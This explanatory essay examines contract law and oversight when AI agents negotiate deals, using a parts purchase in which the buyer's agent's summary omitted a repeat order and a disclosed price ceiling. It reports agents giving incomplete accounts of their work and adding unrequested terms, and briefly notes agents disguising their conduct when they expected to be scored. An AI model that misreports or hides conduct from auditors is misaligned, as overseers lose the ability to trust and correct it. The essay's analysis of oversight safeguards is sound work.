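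The buyer is unlikely to avoid being bound by arguing that the program's acts were not the buyer's own. Commentary by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stocks run low. If the computer issues a purchase order with its owner's name on it, both the order and the signature are the owner's. The commissioners reasoned that a program is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

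Section 14 only removes the objection that no person reviewed the repeat order. Ordinary contract law decides whether the order is a valid term. If the supplier's agent proposed it with the words "Same again in September?", a court would have to decide whether "same" included the price. It would look at the transcript and the circumstances of the deal, and would give little weight to the buyer's summary.

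Under the Act, a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated website can avoid the order if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The shopper must also notify the seller promptly, return the goods or follow the seller's instructions to destroy them, and have gained no benefit from them. This protects only individuals who make the error themselves. If the shopper's own AI agent enters 1,000, the commentary treats that as a system error, generally governed by the ordinary law of mistake.

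The parts buyer has a further difficulty, because these rules concern errors in messages between the two sides. In the supplier deal, the agents wrote what they meant to each other, and the error came later, in the report.

The Act would matter again in July if someone at the company found the clause and emailed a cancellation. The notice counts as received once it enters a system the supplier uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody reads it. An automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived but not what it contained. The same rule can hurt the buyer. If the supplier sends a reminder about the September order to the address the buyer's agent uses for such notices, the buyer has received it even if the agent doesn't pass it on.

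Even if the repeat order is binding, the buyer may not have to pay the full $20,500. Under the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a supplier whose customer refuses the goods can usually recover the full price only if it can't reasonably resell them. Otherwise it can resell them and claim any shortfall from the contract price. If the supplier got $18,500 for the second batch elsewhere, the buyer would owe $2,000 plus costs such as storage, much less than the $8,500 it would lose by accepting parts it doesn't need. A supplier with plenty of stock might claim its lost profit instead, since it could have served both customers.

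### The UN's model law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has written similar rules for countries to adopt. It published them as the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The General Assembly recommended the model law without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024), but it has no force until a country enacts it. A search found no enactments, but that isn't conclusive, because UNCITRAL's *Status of conventions and model laws* covers changes only to the end of 2024, less than a month after the recommendation.

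In a country that enacted Article 5, the buyer could not escape the contract solely because no person had reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome is unexpected.

Article 8, which is optional, gives the buyer more hope. The supplier can't rely on an action by the buyer's agent if two conditions hold:

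- The buyer could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

According to the guide, a party can use this article against a single term or a whole contract. The buyer could therefore try to keep the March order and reject the September one. The buyer would probably fail on the first condition, because repeat orders are common in the parts trade and this one was at the same price, below the buyer's ceiling. The test is what a company in the buyer's position could reasonably have expected, given the kind of contract and the two companies' past dealings, not what the buyer actually expected.

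The result might be different if the agent had ordered 500,000 units for a firm that uses 1,000 a year. The buyer would also have a stronger case on the second condition if the supplier's agent had written, "There's no need to mention September in your report," because that would suggest the supplier's side knew the buyer would be surprised. The buyer would still have to satisfy the first condition.

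### What if the agent were a human employee?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, under that person's control, and owes them loyalty. Software can't be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL takes the same view of automated systems. Courts may still borrow from agency law, because it has dealt for centuries with representatives who exceed their instructions or report badly.

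A human purchasing officer binds her company when she acts within her actual authority, meaning what she reasonably understands the company to want. By that test, a second 500 units exceeded the agent's authority if the buyer had asked for 500. If the buyer set only the $45 ceiling, the answer is less clear, because the repeat order stayed within it.

The supplier could win even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Apparent authority exists when the other side reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. A company that introduces its AI to suppliers as its purchasing agent has probably created that belief. A 500-unit limit on the agent's orders would help the company only if the supplier had seen it.

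If the agent had neither kind of authority, the supplier could argue that the buyer ratified the deal by approving it afterwards. Agency law is more favorable to the principal here, because under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification doesn't bind someone who was unaware of material facts. The date and size of a second order are surely material, so a buyer who accepted the March delivery after reading only the one-sentence report would not have ratified the September order.

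This protection has limits. Under section 4.07, a principal has to ratify a whole transaction or none of it, so the buyer couldn't keep the March price while treating the repeat order as unauthorised, unless the two were separate deals. The commentary on section 4.06 allows a court to find that a principal took the risk of not knowing if it had reason to investigate but approved without doing so. A seller could make that argument against a buyer that routinely approves one-line summaries without opening the log. Once the buyer learns of the repeat order, it will appear to accept it if it stays silent for long.

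Agency law also assumes that agents tell their principals what they know. Section 5.03 imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal when the knowledge is material to the agent's duties. If a human agent had read the cancellation clause, the law would generally treat the buyer as knowing it, and the buyer couldn't blame the supplier for the agent's silence. Under section 8.11, the agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the principal would want. An employee who left out the repeat order would probably have breached this duty. The buyer could dismiss her or claim compensation from her, but it would still owe the supplier.

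The analogy doesn't help the buyer here, because an AI has no money and no legal duties. The buyer could instead claim against the company that provided the agent. The UNCITRAL model law does not affect such claims, so the result would depend largely on the service contract, which may limit what the provider has to pay.

Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. It makes an exception when the agent secretly works against the principal, but not if the exception would harm a third party who acted in good faith. With an AI agent, it can be hard to tell whether the exception applies. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms or advertisers may shape an agent's behaviour as "shadow principals" without the user noticing. A buyer who suspected this would have to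 prove it, and would still lose to a supplier that knew nothing about it.

It's also unclear what an AI agent "knows". An agent may read the July date and then lose it when software compacts its context. A court that treated the agent as a tool could avoid this question by asking only whether the message reached the buyer's system.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a much stranger bargain than the repeat order. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, so orders became scarce. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of not repaying their loans, and automatically bought Ether for them with Bitcoin at the best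 price available.

The best price came from B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that the software could keep running if the exchange had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,093 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value of 12.4 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

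Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore's common law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible set of rules, can also give relief if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no person at B2C2 had seen the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

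The majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts already existed. The court upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract.

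One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and their users shouldn't have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

The parts buyer would probably lose under either approach. An order for 500 more parts at the same price wouldn't strike a reasonable trader as an obvious malfunction. The majority's focus on timing also hurts the buyer's case, because the buyer got its false belief from a summary written after the agents had made the contract, so that belief can't have caused it to agree.

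If a principal relies on a false summary to approve a deal, as the simulated users could in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the principal is already mistaken about a term when the contract forms. The principal would still need to show that the counterparty knew of the mistake, or should have known and took unfair advantage of it.

A supplier that deliberately exploited such mistakes would be in a weaker position. Suppose it told its agent to put renewal clauses in the middle of long messages because buyers' agents tend to miss them there. The supplier would resemble the programmer the majority had in mind, who designs software to profit from other people's errors. The majority also held that a court can consider what the programmer, or the person running the software, learns up to the moment the contract forms. A supplier that discovered the pattern in its logs and kept the agent running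 to exploit it could therefore be at risk too.

*Quoine* is difficult to apply to language models. The software in that case was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so the judges could trace each price back to a choice Boonen had made. Nobody chose the words the buyer's agent used to accept the repeat order. The trial judge said the law would probably develop further for a computer with what might be called "a mind of its own". *Quoine* doesn't settle how, but a future court might look at the instructions a company gave its agent and what its staff knew about how the agent usually behaved.

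### Who answers for what an agent says?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had travelled. Another page on the airline's website had the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel.

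Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

By the same reasoning, if the supplier's agent falsely promised that the parts would fit a certain machine, the supplier couldn't blame its AI. The buyer also couldn't disown a careless statement its own agent made to the supplier. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach. A company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

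*Moffatt* is less useful against a misleading summary, because the summary comes from the principal's own agent. A buyer that rents its agent from a provider could argue that the provider, like Air Canada, failed to take reasonable care over what its system told a customer. The provider would probably point to a warning in its terms that the agent can make mistakes. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but lost that point because it never gave the tribunal a copy. A provider that submitted its terms might do better, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

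### Duties to keep logs and supervise

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and run certain AI systems, and four of its articles cover logs and human oversight. The Act distinguishes between the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
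| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |

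These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, judge whether a person can get credit, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that buys machine parts normally isn't high-risk. An employer's agent that negotiates pay with applicants' agents might be, because the category includes systems used in recruitment and in decisions about the terms of people's work.

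The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Even then, the required log may be less detailed than a principal would like. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't expressly require a copy of every message between agents. Six months is a minimum, and a "suitable period" could be longer for an agent that makes long-term commitments.

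### Could reading summaries satisfy Article 14?

There is a reasonable argument that reading summaries afterward could satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight while a system is in use but not approval of every decision. A recruitment agent that works every day stays in use between negotiations, so someone who reads about Monday's offers can stop it before Tuesday's. The article also allows oversight to vary with the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

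But overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to spot anomalies, interrupt the system, and override or reverse its output. They can't spot an unusual term that the summary leaves out, and an applicant may already have accepted an offer by the time the overseers read about it. The article also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which is hard if they see only the agent's own account of its work.

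Summaries alone would probably not be enough where an agent's decisions seriously affect people and are hard to undo. A company would have a better case if its reviewers could open the full log, regularly did so, and could stop the agent before an offer became binding. This is untested, and a ruling is unlikely before the duties take effect.

Complying with the AI Act also wouldn't determine who owes what under a contract. The Act has no rule that cancels a deal because nobody supervised it properly, so an employer that breached Article 14 could be fined and still have to pay the salary its agent had promised.

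## Which arrangements catch what a summary omits?

The parts buyer could have found the September order by checking its agent's report more carefully. It could also have prevented the agent from placing a second order, or required someone to see the full terms before anything bound the company. Either arrangement would make the buyer less dependent on the summary, so an omission would do less harm. But the buyer has to set them up before the agents start talking, and they work best for terms that fit on a form, such as prices and quantities.

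### Limits that the seller can check

A mandate is usually an instruction that only the agent reads. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard from Google for purchases by agents, turns it into a signed document that sellers and payment companies check before a purchase goes through. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is away, but it is still a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

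AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps of a purchase by an agent. The user first signs an open mandate, which limits what the agent may buy. The agent then shops, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price. The agent signs a closed mandate for that checkout, and the merchant and the payment companies compare it with the user's limits. Conventional code has to make that comparison and run the screen on which the user approves the limits. In a sample purchase from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorises one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the authorisation expires after an hour.

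The parts buyer could authorise a purchase of 500 units from its supplier for up to $22,500, payable by 30 April. A checkout for 1,000 units would fail the quantity check. A second payment in September would also fail, because a mandate covers one purchase unless the user allows repeats.

AP2's checks could still miss a clause in the small print. The checkout for the trainers includes 30-day returns, but AP2 defines no limit for return policies, so a checkout that didn't allow returns would also pass. A seller could also list 500 units and mention the September order only in its terms. The buyer's bank wouldn't pay for that order without a new authorisation, but the buyer might still owe the money. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2 if they write a rule that code can evaluate, which is easy for "returns accepted for at least 30 days" and hard for "no unusual clauses".

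Agents can introduce terms that nobody asked for. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues ran, only an engineer's hourly rate and the length of the contract were open, but the agent offered to lower the rate to $100 in return for guaranteed follow-on work. It is therefore safer for a mandate to list the terms an agent may agree to, and exclude all others, than to list only the forbidden ones.

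A mandate that the seller has checked may also help the buyer in court. A seller whose own software had just read "500 units" would struggle to argue that the buyer's agent had apparent authority to order 1,000.

The buyer wouldn't want to show the supplier every limit, though. A quantity limit protects the buyer when the supplier sees it, but a supplier that sees a price ceiling learns how much more it could have charged. AP2 sends the quantity limit to the merchant, which checks the items, and the price ceiling to the payment companies, which check the amount. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could learn the ceiling. By then the price is fixed, so the harm would come in the next deal.

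The signed documents that Anthropic is reportedly considering would be similar. They would state the user's objectives, the instructions and the rules the agent must follow, according to a Financial Times story relayed by NDTV Profit. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of that story, attributes this to one person close to Anthropic and compares the document to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether counterparties would see the limits. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

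A signature proves that the principal approved the document, but not that the document says what the principal wanted. In AP2 the agent drafts the limits, and if it writes 5,000 instead of 500, the user has to notice the error. The agent must therefore repeat the task back to the user before it shops alone. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers have suggested going further and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

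Strict limits also make the buyer miss some good deals. If the supplier offered 50 free units with an order of 500, a checkout for 550 would fail.

### Keeping discussion apart from commitment

An agent can do much of its work without committing its principal to anything. Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, propose a system in which an agent first asks questions, starts to bargain only when it has enough answers, and needs a person's approval for anything beyond its authority. The system decides whether the agent knows enough by calculating an index:

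Completeness = (required facts the agent has learned) / (all required facts)

Zhao and Li suggest a threshold of about 0.7. Suppose the buyer requires seven facts: the price, quantity, delivery date, payment terms, warranty, any repeat orders, and how to cancel them. An agent that has learned the first five scores 5/7, or 0.71, so it may start bargaining without having asked about repeat orders. Zhao and Li also describe a weighted version. If the last two facts each counted three times as much as the others, the agent would score 5/11, or 0.45, and would have to keep asking. This works only if the buyer thinks to list repeat orders in advance.

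Another check searches each message, before it is sent, for binding language and amounts beyond the agent's limits. The system rewrites "we commit to" as "we're exploring" and asks the principal for approval. If a supplier wants $62,000 and the agent's limit is $60,000, the agent has to stop and tell the principal the situation, the options and the decision it needs.

This check would have the most trouble with short replies. When the supplier's agent asks "Same again in September?", a reply of "Fine" commits the buyer to $20,500 but contains no number and none of the usual phrases. Zhao and Li acknowledge that software trained to spot commitments can miss a paraphrase. The account that goes to the principal has a similar weakness, because it is another summary. It must include at least the last three messages, but the repeat order came up in message 28 of 40.

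GAIA is also only a design. Zhao and Li illustrate it with invented conversations and leave testing to later work. They concede that its summaries may lose legal nuance. Its main drawback is delay, since every escalation pauses the negotiation until the principal answers, and a stricter check causes more escalations. I still think it's a good basic rule that an agent may discuss anything but needs permission to agree to certain things. If the supplier knows the rule too, it can't treat the agent's "Fine" as acceptance.

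### A price set by a formula

Cognizant's arbiter takes the binding step instead of the agents. In the holiday example, its code set the price at $955, using the buyer's ceiling of $1,000, the seller's floor of $910 and a list price of $1,050.

If *U* is the lower of the ceiling and the list price, and *S* is the floor, the arbiter chooses the price *p* that makes this product as large as possible:

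(*U* − *p*) × (*p* − *S*)

The buyer's gain multiplied by the seller's gain is largest at $955, halfway between the buyer's $1,000 ceiling and the seller's $910 floor. Each side gains $45 at that price, for a product of 2,025. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. At $940, the buyer would gain $60 and the seller $30, for a product of 1,800. If the buyer's ceiling were $900, below the seller's floor, the arbiter would report that no agreement was possible.

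When an arbiter can only set a price from the bids it receives, a one-line summary of the deal can be complete, because the arbiter cannot add terms such as a repeat order or a rebate. The log also needs less scrutiny, because the same bids always give the same price.

Neither side's agents see the other's limit, but in this example each side can work it out from the final price, which Cognizant mentions can reveal information. A seller that knows the formula and its own floor of $910 can calculate from a price of $955 that *U* was 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. Since that is below the list price, it must be the buyer's ceiling. The buyer can calculate the seller's floor in the same way. If the buyer could then cancel and bid again with a ceiling of $910, it would get the trip for $910. This is presumably why Cognizant's later hotel demonstration restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking,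 which Cognizant says prevents agents from probing the seller's limits.

Both sides also have a reason to misstate their limits. A buyer that claims a ceiling of $920 pays $915 instead of $955. A seller that claims a floor of $990 gets $995. If both do this, the arbiter finds no deal, although both would have accepted $955.

The bigger problem is that the formula leaves out terms other than price. Cognizant says a midpoint between two prices may not represent factors such as timing, quality, cancellation terms and risk. The parts buyer had to weigh $41 for March against $39 for April, and the right to cancel in July was worth more to it than a small discount. An arbiter could offer a few standard packages, such as "single order" and "order with one repeat", and set a price for each. But any change to the requirements means a new deal, so two companies that want unusual terms would have to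 negotiate them elsewhere.

Both sides need to trust whoever runs the arbiter, and all their deals stop if the arbiter breaks down. Cognizant describes its own demonstrations, which it calls a minimum viable implementation, and gives no results from real trade. The design looks sensible for standard goods at a single price, but it would have left out most of what the agents discussed in the supplier deal.

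### Approval of the terms themselves

Where agents bargain freely, the principal can still insist on approving the result, but then needs to see the terms themselves, not the agent's description of them. In AP2's mode for purchases with the user present, software that contains no language model shows the user the merchant's signed checkout. The attached terms that exposed the missing ball in Pan and colleagues' test worked in much the same way.

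This kind of approval catches a wrong price or an extra order if the screen shows the complete terms and someone reads them, but the buyer would still not learn about the rival's offer or the disclosed ceiling.

Approval also takes time, which is why companies set a threshold. If 2% of 10,000 deals need approval and each approval takes three minutes, the work takes 10 hours, compared with 500 hours for approving every deal. But a threshold for single orders can miss a large total, as it would with the buyer's two orders. AP2's budget limit deals with this by adding up everything the agent has spent under one mandate. The parts buyer would need a total that also includes money it has promised but not yet paid.

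### A list of commitments

After a deal closes, the most useful document to read with the summary is a list of what each side now owes. If the agents accepted their terms in a fixed format, ordinary software can produce this list without using a model to select what is important. For the supplier deal, the list would have four or five lines, one of which would give the second order and the last date to cancel it.

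The list includes only the terms accepted on the form, so it will omit a repeat order that the agents settled only in conversation. A company can reduce this risk with a clause saying that only the listed terms bind either side. Written business contracts often include such a clause, which lawyers call an entire agreement clause. The clause applies to both sides, so a buyer whose agent obtained a promise of free replacements in message 15 would lose it unless the agent had added it to the form.

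Without a fixed format, a language model has to extract the commitments from the transcript. It may miss some, but extracting commitments is a narrower task than writing a summary, and the company can test the model on old deals with known terms.

Most of the effort goes into agreeing on the format, because the supplier's agent has to use it too. After that, each list takes almost no effort to produce. The buyer can also have software put the deadlines into a calendar, so somebody gets a reminder on 10 July even if nobody read the list in the spring.

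### Links from claims to evidence

A link to a message is more useful if the summary also quotes the exact words behind the claim. Software can then easily check whether those words occur in the message, which exposes invented quotations. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, since an agent could accurately quote an offer that the supplier later withdrew.

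A claim missing from the summary has no link to check, so it also helps to work from the transcript back to the summary. Software can search the transcript for every message that contains a date, a month, a sum of money or a word such as "unless", and list those that the summary never cites. That list would include the supplier's question about September and the reply about 17 July.

Suppose 15 of the 40 messages contain such details and the summary cites six of them. The buyer could read the other nine, about 1,350 words, in a little over five minutes, compared with 24 for the whole transcript. Most of the nine would be superseded offers, so a reviewer who sees many such lists may start to skim them. The check also misses terms stated in plain words, such as "we'll only buy from you from now on".

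A simple search can also catch some disclosures. If the buyer's ceiling is $45, software can look for "45" in everything the buyer's agent sent to the supplier. Searching each message before it goes out would be better, because the message could still be stopped. Either way, the search would miss disclosures that don't state the number, such as "we could go four dollars higher".

### Comparing both sides' accounts

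The supplier also gets a summary from its agent, so the two companies could compare summaries. Suppose each agent's summary omits a given term with probability 0.3, and the omissions are independent. Both summaries omit it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The buyer's summary would lack the term in 30% of deals, and the comparison would reveal the omission in 21% of deals, which is 70% of the buyer's omissions.

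If the same things tend to trip up both agents, the comparison works less well. Let *p* be the probability that each summary omits the term and *r* the correlation between the omissions, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Then:

Probability that both omit it = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Both summaries omit the term | Share of the buyer's omissions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
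| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | None |

Two agents built on the same model are likely to share habits, as when Anthropic's coding agents chose the same branch name. Using different models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because any reader can easily miss a clause that appears once in a long message. I don't know of any measurement of how correlated agents' omissions are when they summarize negotiations, so I would treat the 9% as a lower limit when the agents have similar models and instructions.

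The supplier's agent has a strong reason to report a second sale of $20,500, so it may omit the repeat order less often than the buyer's agent does. It has less reason to mention the $820 that the supplier might have to return.

Neither company will want to show the other its full summary, which may contain its negotiating limits and its other options. They can exchange lists of commitments instead, and software can compare those line by line. A mismatch may also show that the agents never agreed, and learning this in the spring costs much less than learning it when the second delivery arrives. But the buyer has to read the supplier's list promptly, because if it includes a September order, the buyer's silence could look like acceptance.

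Against the four things missing from the buyer's one-sentence report, these arrangements perform quite differently:

| Missing from the report | Signed mandate for one order | List of commitments | Comparing both sides' lists | Searching the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat order | Stops it if it is an item in the checkout | Shows it if it is in the accepted terms | Shows it if the supplier lists it | Shows it |
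| Rebate | No effect | Shows it if it is in the accepted terms | Shows it if the supplier lists it | Shows it |
| Rival's offer | No effect | Not a commitment | Unknown to the supplier | Shows it only if the log includes that conversation |
| Disclosed ceiling | No effect | Not a commitment | Not a commitment | Shows it if the agent gave the figure |

The last two rows concern what the agent did before it reached the deal, so no record of the deal itself will contain those actions.

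### Time to cancel

Any later check is more useful if the principal can still cancel the deal. The buyer could tell its suppliers that no order from its agent becomes final for three working days. If somebody reads the list of commitments on the second day, the buyer can still reject the repeat order.

A cancellation period helps catch omissions only if it begins when the buyer receives the full terms and somebody reads them before it ends. The buyer already had a cancellation period but didn't know about it. Even with these conditions met, cancelling can't undo the disclosure of the ceiling.

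Suppliers will want something in return, because during the three days they can't safely ship the goods or promise them to anyone else, and the buyer could use the time to look for a better price. If the supplier charged 1% more, the first order would cost an extra $205. That is worth paying if the buyer has more than about a 2.4% chance of discovering a mistake that would otherwise cost it $8,500 (205 / 8,500 ≈ 0.024). The chance is probably lower for most small orders, so a buyer would do better to ask for a right to cancel only on deals with later obligations. Many countries already give consumers a cooling-off period for online purchases, but companies usually have to negotiate one.

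### How many transcripts to read

A company can't read every transcript, so it may read some at random. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 deals contain a serious problem and it reads *n* of them. If the reader never misses a problem, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (990 choose *n*) / (1,000 choose *n*)

where the fraction is the chance that all *n* transcripts come from the 990 sound deals. If the reader recognises only half the problems it sees, each bad deal has half the chance of being found. People who reviewed coding agents' work did somewhat worse than that on hidden mistakes.

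| Transcripts read | Perfect reader finds at least one | Reader who spots half finds at least one | Reading time at 24 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 22% | 20 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 40% | 40 hours |
| 258 | 95% | 75% | 103 hours |

Even these figures overstate how well random sampling catches problems, because finding one bad deal doesn't reveal the others. A reader who never misses a problem would find an average of only 0.5 of the ten bad deals by reading 50 transcripts. Sampling is better for estimating how common problems are. If a careful reader finds nothing wrong in 50 random transcripts, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its deals are bad. That could still be more than 50 deals, so a clean sample of this size gives only weak reassurance.

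Choosing transcripts by risk finds more bad deals than choosing them at random. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 deals have payments more than three months away or involve a new supplier, and these include eight of the ten bad deals. A reader who recognizes every bad deal and takes all 50 transcripts from this group has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The reader finds two on average, compared with 0.5 under random selection. Software has to pick the group from the accepted terms or the log, not from the agents' summaries.

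The company would never look at the other 800 deals, though, and its idea of what is risky may be wrong or out of date. A supplier that learned the rule could also keep its awkward clauses within three months. Reading 40 transcripts from the risky group and 10 at random from the rest only lowers the chance of finding a bad deal to about 84%, and it gives the company some chance of discovering a kind of problem it hadn't thought of.

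### What a penalty can deter

Checks can prevent misconduct as well as find it, if the people responsible expect to pay for it. Let *a* be the share of deals the company audits, *d* the chance that an audit detects a violation, *F* the penalty, and *G* the gain from the violation. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to commit it when

*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose a supplier gains $500 by slipping an unfavourable clause past the buyer's agent. If the buyer audits 5% of its deals and detects half the violations in them, the supplier gets caught once in 40 attempts on average. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least 500 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $20,000. That is nearly the price of the whole order, and few suppliers would sign a contract with such a penalty. Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty so far beyond the buyer's loss.

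The buyer can lower the required penalty by auditing more deals or auditing them better. If it audits every deal, a $1,000 penalty is enough even if the audits miss half the violations. It can also announce that it will review all its deals with a supplier after finding one violation. A supplier that used the trick in 100 deals would gain $50,000, and random audits would have a 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, chance of catching it at least once. If the review then found every instance, a penalty of about $540 for each would be enough. For many suppliers, losing a regular customer would be a large enough penalty. Reading the 100 transcripts would cost the buyer about $2,400, which it would spend only after finding a violation.

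All of this can deter the company that provides the agent, a supplier, or an employee who writes the agent's instructions, because each has money or a job to lose, but an AI agent has neither. Its developer can penalise false reports during training, which may change how the model behaves later, but a buyer who rents the agent can't do that. Telling an agent that someone may audit it could even backfire if it responds by disguising its conduct, as many of OpenAI's agents did when they expected to be scored.

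A penalty also can't deter an honest mistake. If the agent left out the July date because its software had deleted it from the context, the agent gained nothing from the omission and made no choice that a penalty could change. But the provider could have kept a ledger of commitments or written the report from the full transcript. A contract that makes the provider pay part of the losses from its agent's omissions would give it a reason to do so, though it would presumably charge for taking on the risk.
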